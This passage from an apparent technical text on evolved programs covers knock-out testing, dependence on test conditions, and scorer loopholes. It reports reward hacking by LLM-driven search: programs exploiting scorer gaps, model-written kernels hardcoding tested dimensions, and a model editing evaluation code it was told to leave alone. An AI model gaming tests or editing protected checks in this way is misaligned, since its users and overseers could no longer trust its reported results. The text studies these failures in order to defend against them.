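The count of 17 instructions seemed too low, because the shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 and couldn't copy itself. They found that the evolved program was partly redundant, so knocking out one instruction at a time had missed some of the instructions it used. They concluded that their counts were minimum estimates.

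### When a knock-out test gives the wrong answer

A few lines are enough to reproduce the problem with the 17 instructions:

```
a = x * x
b = x * x
output max(a, b)
```

Setting either a or b to 0 leaves the output at x², but setting both to 0 makes the output 0. An experimenter who tests each line separately and then deletes every line that seemed unused will therefore break the program.

The remedy depends on the purpose. To get a shorter program, one can make each successful deletion permanent before testing the next part, as Thompson did when he clamped cells one after another. Once a has been deleted, the test shows that b is essential. Which copy survives depends on the order of testing, so a second run in another order may give a different, perhaps shorter, program. To find out which parts contribute to the behaviour, one can also remove them in pairs. A program of 60 instructions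 has 1,770 pairs, which is often manageable, but 34,220 triples. A quicker way to find possible duplicates is to record every intermediate value during a run and look for parts that compute the same thing.

Deleting lines one at a time can also make unnecessary lines look essential. If one line adds 1 and the next subtracts 1, deleting either one changes the result, but deleting both does not. Simplifying the algebra usually reveals such pairs. Deleting whole blocks of neighbouring lines before trying single lines can find those it misses.

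Deletions that each do little harm can add up to a large loss. Suppose an experimenter accepts any deletion that lowers the score by less than 0.5 points, and 20 parts contribute 0.3 points each. If the experimenter compares each new version only with the previous one, all 20 deletions pass and the program loses 6 points. Several cells in the corner of Thompson's circuit had small effects that added up in this way. The experimenter should instead compare each new version with the original and limit the total loss. A limit of 0.5 points would rule out the second deletion in the example, because it would bring the total loss to 0.6.

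**Noise hides small losses.** If scores vary from run to run, a harmful deletion can look harmless by luck. Let s be the standard deviation of the score between runs and d the smallest loss worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

runs = 15.7 × (s / d)²

With s = 1 point and d = 0.5, that is 63 runs of the original and 63 of the reduced program. Halving d to 0.25 raises it to about 250 runs each. Using the same inputs and random seeds for both versions can lower these numbers a great deal, because much of the noise then affects both scores equally. (The seeds must be for separate streams, or the problem with deleted random draws returns.)

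**Tests may never reach a branch.** This function returns the size of a number without its sign:

```
def size(x):
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    return x
```

If all the tests use positive numbers, deleting the first two lines of the body changes no score but makes the function wrong for every negative number. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run during a test, will show that the third line never ran. The experimenter should then construct an input that reaches that line, or show that none exists.

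It can be hard for software to show that no input reaches a branch. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 62 kinds of branch that can never run, and both compilers and programming editors missed most of them. In one, the code rounds a down to get b and then checks whether a is less than b. The researchers also trained a small language model to find and explain such code, and it did much better than existing tools. Much of that success was on branches they had inserted themselves, so a language model's output on an evolved program is best treated as a suggestion to test. If nobody can settle whether a branch is reachable, replacing it with an error message is safer than deleting it, because a later input that needs the branch will then produce a visible failure instead of a wrong answer.

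### Testing the reduced program

The stripped program should be tested against the original, even if each deletion passed its own test. The comparison should cover outputs as well as scores, because two ants can collect 89 stones by different routes. It should also cover running time if that affects the result, as it does when sensing uses up one of the ant's 400 steps.

Sometimes a complete check is possible. A program for the 11-input multiplexer has only 2,048 possible inputs, so the computer can try them all. The five-line example can only produce a polynomial of degree 2 or less, and two such polynomials that agree at three points are identical. Both versions return 0, 1 and 4 for inputs of 0, 1 and 2, so the reduction is correct in exact arithmetic.

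Most programs have too many possible inputs to check them all, so the reduced version is compared with the original on a sample. If the two agree on N randomly drawn inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about 3/N of such inputs. With 3,000 inputs, that is one in a thousand. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, so it helps to add extreme values by hand. Agreement also shows only that the reduced program behaves like the original. Held-out tests are needed to check whether either version works under new conditions.

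### How 21 statements became Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues applied most of these steps to a program that other people then used. They evolved an *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. At each training step, it receives the gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the error, and returns an update. The search started from AdamW, then the standard optimiser, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time. The researchers deliberately left unused statements in during the search, because a large change might need several mutations.

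By the end of a search, about 70% of statements had no effect on the output. The computer found these by tracing dependencies forwards, recording which statements had contributed to each variable. A backward pass gives the same result.

The raw program behind Lion was leaner than that average, with 8 unused statements out of 21. Tracing leaves 13, and the tidied version that Chen and colleagues print has 12, because it multiplies by the learning rate once at the end instead of twice along the way. They then cut it to six by hand:

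- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine. The program stored its result for the next training step, which overwrote it without using it. A trace that looks at only one step has to keep this statement.
- They deleted two statements that limited the size of the gradient and took its arcsine. These did affect the output, but the optimiser performed no worse without them.
- They replaced three statements that together divided a number by its own absolute value. The result is 1 or −1, so a single sign function does the job. (The two versions differ at exactly zero, where the original divides zero by zero.)
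- They merged two stored averages into one.

In ordinary notation, with g for the gradient, w for the weights and m for a running average of past gradients, Lion is

```
c      = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g
update = rate * (sign(c) + decay * w)
m      = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * g
```

The merged average in Lion only approximates the evolved program. That program combined two averaging steps with constants of about 0.9 and 1.109, whose product is 0.998. Chen and colleagues rounded the second constant to 1.1, which gives the 0.99 in Lion. With 0.998, the influence of an old gradient takes about 390 training steps to fall by half, and with 0.99 it takes about 69. Lion is therefore similar but not equivalent to the program that evolved, so the evidence for it has to come from tests of Lion itself.

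Chen and colleagues ran many such tests, including knock-outs on the reduced program. Lion uses one constant, 0.9, to compute the update and another, 0.99, to maintain the average. The second constant was worth keeping, because an image classifier called ViT-B/16 reached 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet photographs when trained with Lion, but only 79.5% when both constants were 0.9 and 79.9% when both were 0.99. Both single-constant versions also did worse than AdamW, which reached 80.1%.

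They also say that the simplification still needed a person, although a search can do part of it. With the mutation that inserts statements switched off, the search can only delete or alter statements, and it tends to remove those that contribute little.

Lion's record was mixed from the start. It saves memory by storing one running average where AdamW stores two, and Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But language models trained with Lion on a very large, high-quality data set predicted text no better than those trained with the optimiser it was meant to replace, and Chen and colleagues expected no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples. Software libraries such as Optax and Keras have since added Lion, but AdamW has remained the usual choice.

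## Checking whether a solution depends on its test conditions

A stripped program can match the original on every comparison and still fail in use, because both versions may need something that never changed while the search was scoring candidates. Let e stand for all the conditions of a test, such as the temperature, the choice of inputs and the version of the simulator. The search only ever computes

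score(p, e₀)

where p is a program and e₀ is the conditions as they happened to be. If two programs tie under e₀, selection by score treats them alike, even if one works everywhere and the other works nowhere else. A program can therefore rely on anything that is constant in e₀ at no cost to its score.

Suppose the task is to return x² and the only test inputs are 0 and 1. Then x, x², x³ and every higher power pass. A search that breaks ties by choosing the smaller program will select x, the wrong answer, over x * x, because x has one node and x * x has three. Adding 2 as a third test input leaves x² as the only power that passes.

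The constant that a solution depends on may be a physical condition, a narrow choice of test cases, or a mistake in the simulator or scoring program. These need different checks. Testing on new inputs exposes a program that works only on the old ones, but it usually doesn't expose a program that exploits a bug in the scorer, because the same scorer evaluates the new results.

### Physical conditions

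Whitley and colleagues began their 2021 experiments by measuring how much four iCE40 chips of the same model differ. They built an oscillator by hand, a chain through all the logic blocks in the chip's central column, and loaded it onto each chip at room temperature. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

They then evolved an oscillator for a chosen frequency. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose through 2 volts in one second, and the score was

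score = 1 / | target − count |

The best circuit reached the target, but its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and repeated measurements missed the target by up to 100 Hz. The score depended on the number of pulses, not their spacing, so irregular pulses didn't lower it.

On two other chips of the same model, this circuit gave no measurable output. On a third it ran at about 30 kHz, a very different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to 0 volts. After the chip was refrigerated to 7 °C, the output took several minutes to appear, as the chip warmed towards its usual temperature. The circuit recovered from both the heating and the cooling.

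The test covered one evolved circuit on three new chips, which is too few to give a reliable failure rate. Whitley and colleagues also transferred only the best circuit, and Thompson's relocation experiment suggests that another member of the population might have worked. But the hand-built oscillator ran on all four chips tested, so the differences between chips don't stop every oscillator.

Bell Labs had a similar problem two decades earlier. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) were scored as close to their target frequencies, but they were running at a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target. They scored well because of *aliasing*, which happens when an instrument samples a signal too rarely to follow it. For example, if the instrument reads the voltage 1,000 times a second, a 1,100 Hz wave gives exactly the same readings as a 100 Hz wave, so a search for a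 100 Hz oscillator would accept a circuit running at eleven times that frequency. The frequencies of the Bell Labs circuits also shifted with temperature and from one chip to another.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, with no capacitors to set the timing. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so to get the search started he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

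Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby PCs. These signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

The circuits that did oscillate had dependencies of their own:

- Replacing the transistors in a typical circuit with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.
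- In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because current flowed to ground through the instrument. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where the circuit worked once a resistor stood in for the oscilloscope.
- Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit restored it, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the programmable switches were set in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order produced.

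The measuring instrument and the order of setup belong on any list of test conditions. Both are easier to foresee than a soldering iron, which few people would have listed.

### Test cases that leave out part of the job

Software repair provides the clearest evidence on narrow test cases. GenProg, a genetic programming system, searched for changes that would make a faulty C program pass all its tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) later checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

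They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and then checked whether it removed the defect. They did the same for RSRepair, which searches at random, and for a third system, AE. They also wrote a deliberately crude system, Kali, that can only remove functionality.

| System | Defects attempted | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
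|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Deleting code can make a program pass its tests without fixing it. Suppose a program crashes when it checks a password containing an accented letter, and one test uses such a password. Deleting the whole check stops the crash but lets anyone log in. If no test tries a wrong password, every test now passes. Some of the real patches similarly removed useful functions or introduced new security holes.

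These numbers have two separate causes. The first is a mistake in the scoring program. Some of the scripts that accepted patches checked only whether the program had exited without reporting an error, not whether its output was right. For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg was supposed to have fixed, no patch gave the right outputs even on the existing tests. The second is that the test cases were too narrow. Each of the other 18 defects had at least one patch that passed the tests, but for 16 of them, no patch was correct.

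When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added test cases that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg wherever it had gone wrong, it produced no patches. One reason is that GenProg scores a candidate by the tests it passes, and most of these programs initially failed only one test, so the score could not distinguish a nearly correct repair from a useless change. Another is that the correct repair was often outside the search space. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that, where these systems had produced only plausible but wrong patches, the correct patches found by two later systems lay outside the earlier systems' search spaces.

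Deleting code can be a correct fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives the example of a Kali patch for a text-comparison function in PHP's standard library. The patch removed functionality and was equivalent to the developers' own fix, which deleted an entire if statement. A reviewer therefore has to ask what the deleted code was for, which can't be determined from the test results alone.

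Programs written by language models have the same weakness. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and its speed often depends on the dimensions of the data. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that model-written kernels often have the tested dimensions written directly into the code. It also cites a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench, a benchmark for such kernels, in which the best model's kernels fell from 1.43 times the speed of the reference code to 0.88 times.

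### Errors in the simulator or the scoring program

A simulated circuit can't pick up radio signals unless the simulator includes them. As Bird and Layzell point out, the experimenter decides in advance what a simulated system can interact with. But the simulator's errors are also constant, and a candidate can depend on them.

Mrazek and Vasicek's *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform* describes failures both when circuits were evolved in simulation and when they were evolved on hardware. One group evolved transistor circuits in a fast simulator with a rough transistor model, and the search tended to produce circuits that didn't work correctly. Another researcher, Trefzer, evolved logic gates on a real array of transistors, and about half of them failed when he simulated them. A difference between simulated and physical results therefore doesn't show by itself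 which one misled the search.

Leaving one detail out of a simulator can change a circuit's score. Mrazek and Vasicek print a four-transistor exclusive-or circuit whose output voltage is weaker than it should be for two of the four input combinations. Their simulator distinguishes full from weakened voltages, and their scoring gives 5 points for a correct output but only 2 for a weakened one, so the circuit would get 14 points out of 20. With a simulator that modeled only 0 and 1, it would get all 20.

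Scoring programs for LLM-driven search have similar gaps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's runs, where programs scored well through loopholes in the set-up without solving the problem. One cause was checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Another was scoring that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

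Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran three LLM-driven search systems on five tasks, 40 times each, and compared the winners with the best of many programs that a model had written independently. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for maximum throughput. The best program from one system, AdaEvolve, scored 5.06 times as high as the independent programs, but it had scheduled only 3 of the transactions. The scorer did not check that all 300 were scheduled.

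When Oved and colleagues gave credit only to programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02. For another system, EvoX, all 40 winning programs had already done so, so its advantage stayed at 1.04. A single run that finds no loophole is weak evidence that the scorer is sound, because other runs may find one.

A loophole of this kind does more harm than a tie between a narrow solution and a general one, because the invalid program scores higher than any valid program and selection spreads it. In the worst run on the scheduling task, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that trick produces.

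The scorer can also rely on incorrect data supplied by the program. In the Cloudcast task, programs plan how to send data through a network as cheaply as possible. The scorer calculated the cost from the connection data in the submitted plan instead of the network it had given the program, so a plan could deliver all the data and be scored at a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the original network revealed the problem.

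Useful-looking information in the input can have the same effect. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a measure of how complicated a geometric singularity is. The measure was meant to track progress as a standard procedure simplifies the singularity step by step. In the first few runs, evolved functions used quantities that change simply because the procedure is running, such as a count of certain objects it had created. Such a function can indicate steady progress without measuring the singularity.

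### A procedure for checking

The check compares the program's score under the original conditions with its score under changed ones.

1. List everything that was constant during scoring.
2. Score the program several times under the original conditions. This gives a reference value and shows how much the score varies by chance.
3. Change one item at a time, across the range that the program will meet in use.
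4. Change several items together.
5. Compare each result with the reference value, and with a simple hand-written solution under the same changes.

The cases above suggest most of the list:

| Kept constant | Change to try |
|---|---|
| Chip, computer or robot | Another of the same model |
| Temperature, supply voltage, nearby equipment | Both ends of the expected range, with nearby equipment on and off |
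| Measuring instrument | A different instrument or sampling rate |
| Starting state and order of setting up | A different order, or a start after long use |
| Test inputs | New inputs of the same kind, then sizes and kinds the search never used |
| Random seeds and time limits | New seeds and longer runs |
| Simulator | The real system, or a second simulator |
| Scoring program | An independent scorer that uses the original problem data |

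Changing one condition at a time shows which condition matters, but it can miss failures that occur only when two conditions change together. Suppose a circuit tolerates a 15% slowdown, and heat and low voltage each slow it by 10%. It passes when each is tested separately but fails when both occur at once.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Eight conditions with three settings each have 6,561 combinations, compared with 16 single changes. A random sample can still work well. If a failure needs one particular setting of each of two conditions, a random combination triggers it 1 time in 9, and at least one of 30 random combinations will trigger it 97% of the time. If the failure needs particular settings of three conditions, the chance that any of the 30 will trigger it falls to 68%.

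Step 5 includes a hand-written solution because the new conditions may simply be harder. Suppose an evolved program drops from 90 points to 70 on larger inputs, while a hand-written one drops from 80 to 75. The evolved program has lost 20 points, but the added difficulty probably accounts for about 5 of them. It also now scores lower than the hand-written program, which no one would have expected from the original scores. Whitley and colleagues' hand-built oscillator served a similar purpose by showing how ordinary variation between chips affects a simple design.

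For a physical device, the whole final population is worth testing, not just the best individual, because testing fifty circuits takes little time compared with evolving them.

The first step in checking a scoring program is to give it useless entries, such as an empty schedule, a constant output or the unchanged input, and confirm that each gets the lowest score. Thompson in effect did this when he adjusted his two constants so that a circuit that copied its input would score zero. The next step is to look at what the winning program produced, which would have been enough to reveal the problem with the three-transaction schedule.

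A full audit doesn't require re-executing every candidate. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-executed a candidate only if it scored higher than the best program that had already passed their check. This took about six re-executions per run instead of two hundred. They recommend having the scorer record how much of the task each candidate completed, which would make re-execution unnecessary for this kind of error.

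### Varying the conditions during the search

A check after the search can reject a program that depends on its test conditions, but this leaves the user without a usable program. The alternative is to vary the conditions while the search scores programs, so that a program that depends on any of them scores lower.

For the tone discriminator, Thompson had proposed scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures. He took up this idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), using an apparatus he called the Evolvatron. Whitley and colleagues write that it exposed circuits to controlled environmental stresses during evolution to make the final design more robust. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued this work.

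With ten chips tested one after another, a search the size of the original would take 145 days. Testing them in parallel would keep the time at two weeks but require ten complete set-ups, each with its own temperature control.

Several scores per candidate also have to become one, and the obvious method may bring the problem back:

| Circuit | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Average | Worst |
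|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Selecting by average score favours A, which barely works on the fourth chip, while selecting by worst score favours B. But early in a search nearly every candidate fails on at least one chip, so the worst scores may all be zero and provide no basis for choosing between candidates. A sensible compromise is to start with the average and move towards the worst score once most candidates work on most chips.

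Varying the test cases has produced some of AlphaEvolve's more convincing results. A Kakeya set is a set of points, with coordinates counted modulo a prime p, that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes scoring each program on many large values of p and averaging the results, so that a construction tailored to one prime would gain little. In three dimensions, this led to a construction with at most

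p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. An AI system called Deep Think produced proofs for many of the constructions, and in one case the researchers converted the proof into a form that a computer could check. A proof covers infinitely many primes that no test could reach, which makes it the best check available, though it is an option for few evolved programs. The mathematicians also found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve saw earlier solutions only for small cases.

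For simulators, the best-known remedy is to add random variation. Nick Jakobi developed this method in the 1990s for evolving robot controllers. He divided a simulator's features into the few that the behaviour should rely on and all the rest. He modelled the first group with reasonable care and varied it slightly. He randomly varied the rest so much from one trial to the next that a controller relying on any of it scored inconsistently.

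Suppose a robot has to turn left or right at a junction depending on which side of the corridor had a lamp. Its controller shouldn't rely on the exact length of the corridor, so the simulator picks a new length for every trial. A controller that turns after a fixed number of steps then fails in most trials. Jakobi evolved controllers this way for a maze of this kind and for an eight-legged walking robot, and they worked on the real machines. The simulators could be simple and fast because they didn't need to model accurately the features that the controller must ignore.

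In earlier experiments, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found that controllers transferred best when the simulated noise was close to that of the real sensors. When the simulated noise was much greater, the search could produce controllers that depended on it to work.

Random conditions make scores less reliable, so each candidate needs more trials. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) warn that requiring robustness can increase the number of trials, though they add that noise may help a search. They also show that a small evolved circuit can be robust. Their robot controller, which had 32 bits of memory and a few other components, used sonar to steer away from walls and kept working if any one of the bits became stuck at 0 or 1.

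Jakobi's method requires the designer to know which features should matter. Randomising a feature that the task needs will make the search fail or find an overcautious solution, while a controller can still rely on any irrelevant feature that the designer leaves constant.

### Closing loopholes in the scorer

Randomly varying the test conditions doesn't help if the scorer rewards the wrong thing under all of them. The scorer then has to change, preferably before the next run, because programs that exploit a loophole displace those that solve the task. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper in which a second language-model agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the tests. If the agent judges that a candidate exploits the evaluation, that candidate can't become a parent. This adds a model session for every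 passing candidate, and the second agent can make mistakes.

A hard rule in the scorer is more dependable when possible. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for a policy that decides which entries to keep when a language model's memory of earlier text runs short of space. The evaluator did not check that the number of entries matched the memory budget, so a program could keep too many and still receive a valid score. The researchers added a one-line check, corrected the two evolved programs and repeated the tests.

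The search then found another loophole, in code it was not supposed to edit. Markers in the file showed which block the model was allowed to change, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them when the model submitted its changes as edits, and the default prompt didn't mention them. The researchers discarded the program from iteration 1,264 and reported the one from iteration 1,073.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which gives advice on using LLM-driven search for computer systems, recommends restricted edits for this reason. Exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files. The KV cache case shows that the software must enforce the restriction, because an instruction in a comment to leave some code unchanged is not enough.

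### Choosing the final program on held-out tests

The easiest remedy, which leaves scoring unchanged, is to set aside some test cases before the search starts, run the search on the rest, and then pick the final program by its score on the held-out cases. A program that fits only the cases used in the search will usually score lower on the held-out cases than one that also works on new cases.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that two of four LLM-driven frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the programming problems on which they were re-scored with private tests.

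When the aim is to make code faster, *SpecBench* (2026) counts a program as exploiting the tests if the program runs faster than the original code on the public cases but is no faster, or fails, on the private ones. This rule would miss a program that is twice as fast on the public cases and only 5% faster on the private ones, so the size of the gap is worth recording too, which *SpecBench* does with a second measure.

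The winner's held-out score is too optimistic, however, because the user chose the program for having a high one. Suppose the candidates are all equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation s. On average, the best of them will appear better than it is by about

- 1.5 × s with 10 candidates
- 2.5 × s with 100 candidates
- 3.2 × s with 1,000 candidates

If s is 2 points, the winner of 100 will look about 5 points better than it really is. An unbiased estimate therefore needs cases that weren't used to choose the winner. The full procedure uses one set of cases to score programs during the search, a second to choose the final program, and a third to measure that program once at the end.

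The last set stays reliable only as long as nobody acts on its results. If a user sees a disappointing final score, changes the prompt, runs the search again and repeats this ten times, they have used the "final" set to choose among ten programs, which makes it part of the search. The user then needs new cases, which are scarce in some fields. Setting cases aside also leaves fewer for the search, so the search is more likely to overfit them.

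Testing on held-out cases also leaves any flaw in the scorer in place. A new batch of 300 transactions would not have caught the program that scheduled only three, because the scorer would have accepted the same trick again. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) shows that some exploits can survive better tests. It re-examined GPU kernels written by language models, taking the best of five attempts at each problem rather than the results of an evolutionary search. After it corrected the speed comparison and added hidden tests with four kinds of input, 453 kernels still appeared correct and faster than the reference. Two language models then read the code of all 453, and the audit confirmed six more exploits. That is only about 1.3%, but a search that selects for high scores could favour kernels like those six.

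These methods cover only conditions that somebody thought to vary. No planned test would have included Bird and Layzell's soldering iron. Having someone else run the program in another place, with different equipment and their own scoring code, partly addresses this problem because it changes many unlisted conditions at once. It may reveal that the solution depends on its test conditions, but it won't show which one caused a failure.

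### When one device is enough

Dependence on a condition is a defect only if the condition will change. Some engineers use evolution because it can fit hardware to one particular device. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters whose components vary slightly between units because of manufacturing. Evolutionary search tunes each filter to correct its own errors, so the manufacturer can use cheaper components and discard fewer units. It doesn't matter that the settings for one phone would be wrong for another.

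The same argument applies to people and data. Gordon and Bentley mention a controller for an artificial hand that adapts to its owner's muscle signals, and a compression method that evolves a new function for each image a spacecraft sends. Whitley and colleagues go further and argue that designing around a chip's imperfections is wasteful when a search could use them. They cite work in which evolved adjustments corrected the timing errors of individual chips after manufacture.

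Specialising in this way requires a search for every device, so whether it is practical depends on how long one search takes. When Thompson moved his population to a new part of the chip, the extra generations it needed there took about seven hours of testing. That might be acceptable for a scientific instrument, but a phone would probably need much faster tests.

Even then, the user has to work out which conditions will stay constant. A filter that needs to work in only one phone still has to work in winter and summer, and as the battery ages. Its tests can leave out other phones but should vary the temperature and supply voltage.

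## Reading an evolved program, compared with a human-written one

A program can have no unused code, work under every condition it will run in, and still be hard to understand. The two programs below both take four bits, x, y, z and w, and check whether x differs from y and z differs from w.

```
left_differs  = (x != y)
right_differs = (z != w)
answer = left_differs and right_differs
```

```
t = x*z + y*w - x*w - y*z
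answer = t*t
```

Both programs give the right answer for all 16 inputs (the second returns 1 for yes and 0 for no). The second works because t is (x − y) × (z − w) multiplied out, which is zero if x = y or z = w. It is a line shorter than the first, and all four of its products are necessary.

The first program is easier to read for several reasons:

- Its parts have separate roles. One line compares x with y, and another compares z with w.
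- The parts hardly interact. The last line uses only two results, so a reader can check the first line without thinking about z or w.
- The names describe the values.
- The reader knows what the programmer intended. If left_differs came out true for two matching bits, the reader would call it a bug.

In the second program, every product combines a bit from one pair with a bit from the other. Knock-out tests would show that each product matters, but no product compares x with y. Thompson and Layzell warned of this problem, that the question "what is this part for?" may have no answer.

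A search that scores only outputs would give both programs 16 out of 16. Its scoring doesn't reward giving parts separate roles or limiting how they interact, and classic genetic programming doesn't involve choosing names. A reader also can't compare each line of an evolved program with what someone intended it to do, because the fitness function records only what the user wanted from the whole program.

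### Goals that change but share sub-goals

A search can favour separate parts if the task keeps changing in the right way. Kashtan and Alon (2005) showed this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved small circuits of NAND gates with four input bits. In some runs the goal stayed the same throughout. In others it switched every 20 generations between two goals:

```
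goal 1:  (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
goal 2:  (x XOR y) OR  (z XOR w)
```

XOR is true when its inputs differ, so the two programs above compute goal 1. The goals use the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results.

The search found working circuits with no clear division into parts when the goal was fixed, but *modular* circuits when the goal kept switching. In a modular circuit, the gates form groups, with many connections within each group and few between groups. The modular circuits also adapted quickly each time the goal switched.

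Counting cases and gates shows why switching could have this effect. Goal 1 is true for 4 of the 16 inputs and goal 2 for 12, and they disagree on 8, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal gets only half the cases right when the goal changes. A designer could build each XOR from four NAND gates, then add two gates for AND or three for OR. The eight gates in the XORs would serve both goals, and only the last two or three would have to change. Similarly, changing "and" to "or" adapts the first of the two short programs to goal 2, but the second has no single place to make the change.

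Circuits that need few changes recover sooner each time the goal switches, and so leave more offspring. Kashtan and Alon similarly suggest that changing goals lead the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to correspond to modular networks.

To measure modularity, they used a standard quantity from network research. Divide the network into groups and calculate

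Q = sum over groups of [ l / L − (d / 2L)² ]

where L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. The second term is roughly the share of connections that would fall inside the group by chance. Suppose a network has ten connections and two groups. If each group has four connections inside and two run between the groups, then Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. If each group has only two inside and six run between them, Q = 2 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.1. Kashtan and Alon rescaled Q to compare networks of different kinds, and measured some biological ones too, including the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*.

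The method is seriously limited as a way to get readable programs, because someone has to write several goals that share sub-goals, which requires already knowing how to divide the task. This division is easy for four-bit logic, but nobody could have listed the sub-goals of Thompson's tone discriminator before the search. The circuits were also tiny. A second experiment, with small neural networks that had to detect patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image, again used a task that the experimenters had divided in advance.

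High modularity doesn't guarantee that a person can describe what each group does, because Q depends only on the wiring. Finding modules in a network also doesn't prove that changing goals produced them, since some biologists argue that modules and recurring patterns can arise from the way a network grows, without selection for them.

### A majority vote with no one counting

People have also worked out how some evolved programs with no visible parts operate. The best example comes from James Crutchfield, Melanie Mitchell and Rajarshi Das, who evolved *cellular automata* in the 1990s. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, using the same rule and only the states of nearby cells.

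The main task in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, uses a ring of 149 cells, each starting as 0 or 1. Within 298 steps, every cell must change to or keep whichever value was in the majority at the start. Even one wrong cell at the end counts as failure.

A program with access to the whole ring could just count the 1s, but here each cell's rule uses only the cell itself and three neighbours on each side. The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of those seven cells, failed in all 10,000 trials because the ring soon settles into solid blocks of 0s and 1s that never change. Researchers have since proved that no rule of this kind can give the right answer for every starting row on rings of every size.

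Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 bits, one for each pattern, that gives the cell's next value. The search kept 100 tables, scored each on 100 random starting rows, copied the best 20 unchanged and bred the other 80 from them, for 100 generations. Crutchfield and colleagues repeated this 300 times and found three strategies. The accuracies below are for one rule of each type on a harder test, whose starting rows were nearly evenly split:

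| Strategy | Runs that ended with it | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer almost every time | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Spread any large enough block | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Compare the sizes of regions | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-spreading rule turns every cell to 1 unless the row contains a run of eight or more 0s, which it then spreads round the ring. Rules like this scored about 90% during the search, where many starting rows had a large majority of 0s or 1s and a long run of 0s was a good sign that 0s were in the majority. Their accuracy depends on the size of the ring. In a ring of 999 cells, such runs are common even when 1s are in the majority, and the block-spreading rule does no better than chance.

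The third strategy appeared in only nine runs. Here is the complete program for the rule in the table, with each character standing for four bits:

```
0504058605000F77
037755877BFFB77F
```

The rule contains no unused lines to remove and no names to look up. Sixty-three of its 128 bits are 1s, close to the theoretical ideal of half for this task, but that may mean little. *Leveraging Evolutionary Search to Discover Self-Adaptive and Self-Organizing Cellular Automata* (2014), which evolved rules in a different form for the same task, found almost no correlation between the share of 1s and fitness (a rank correlation of 0.106).

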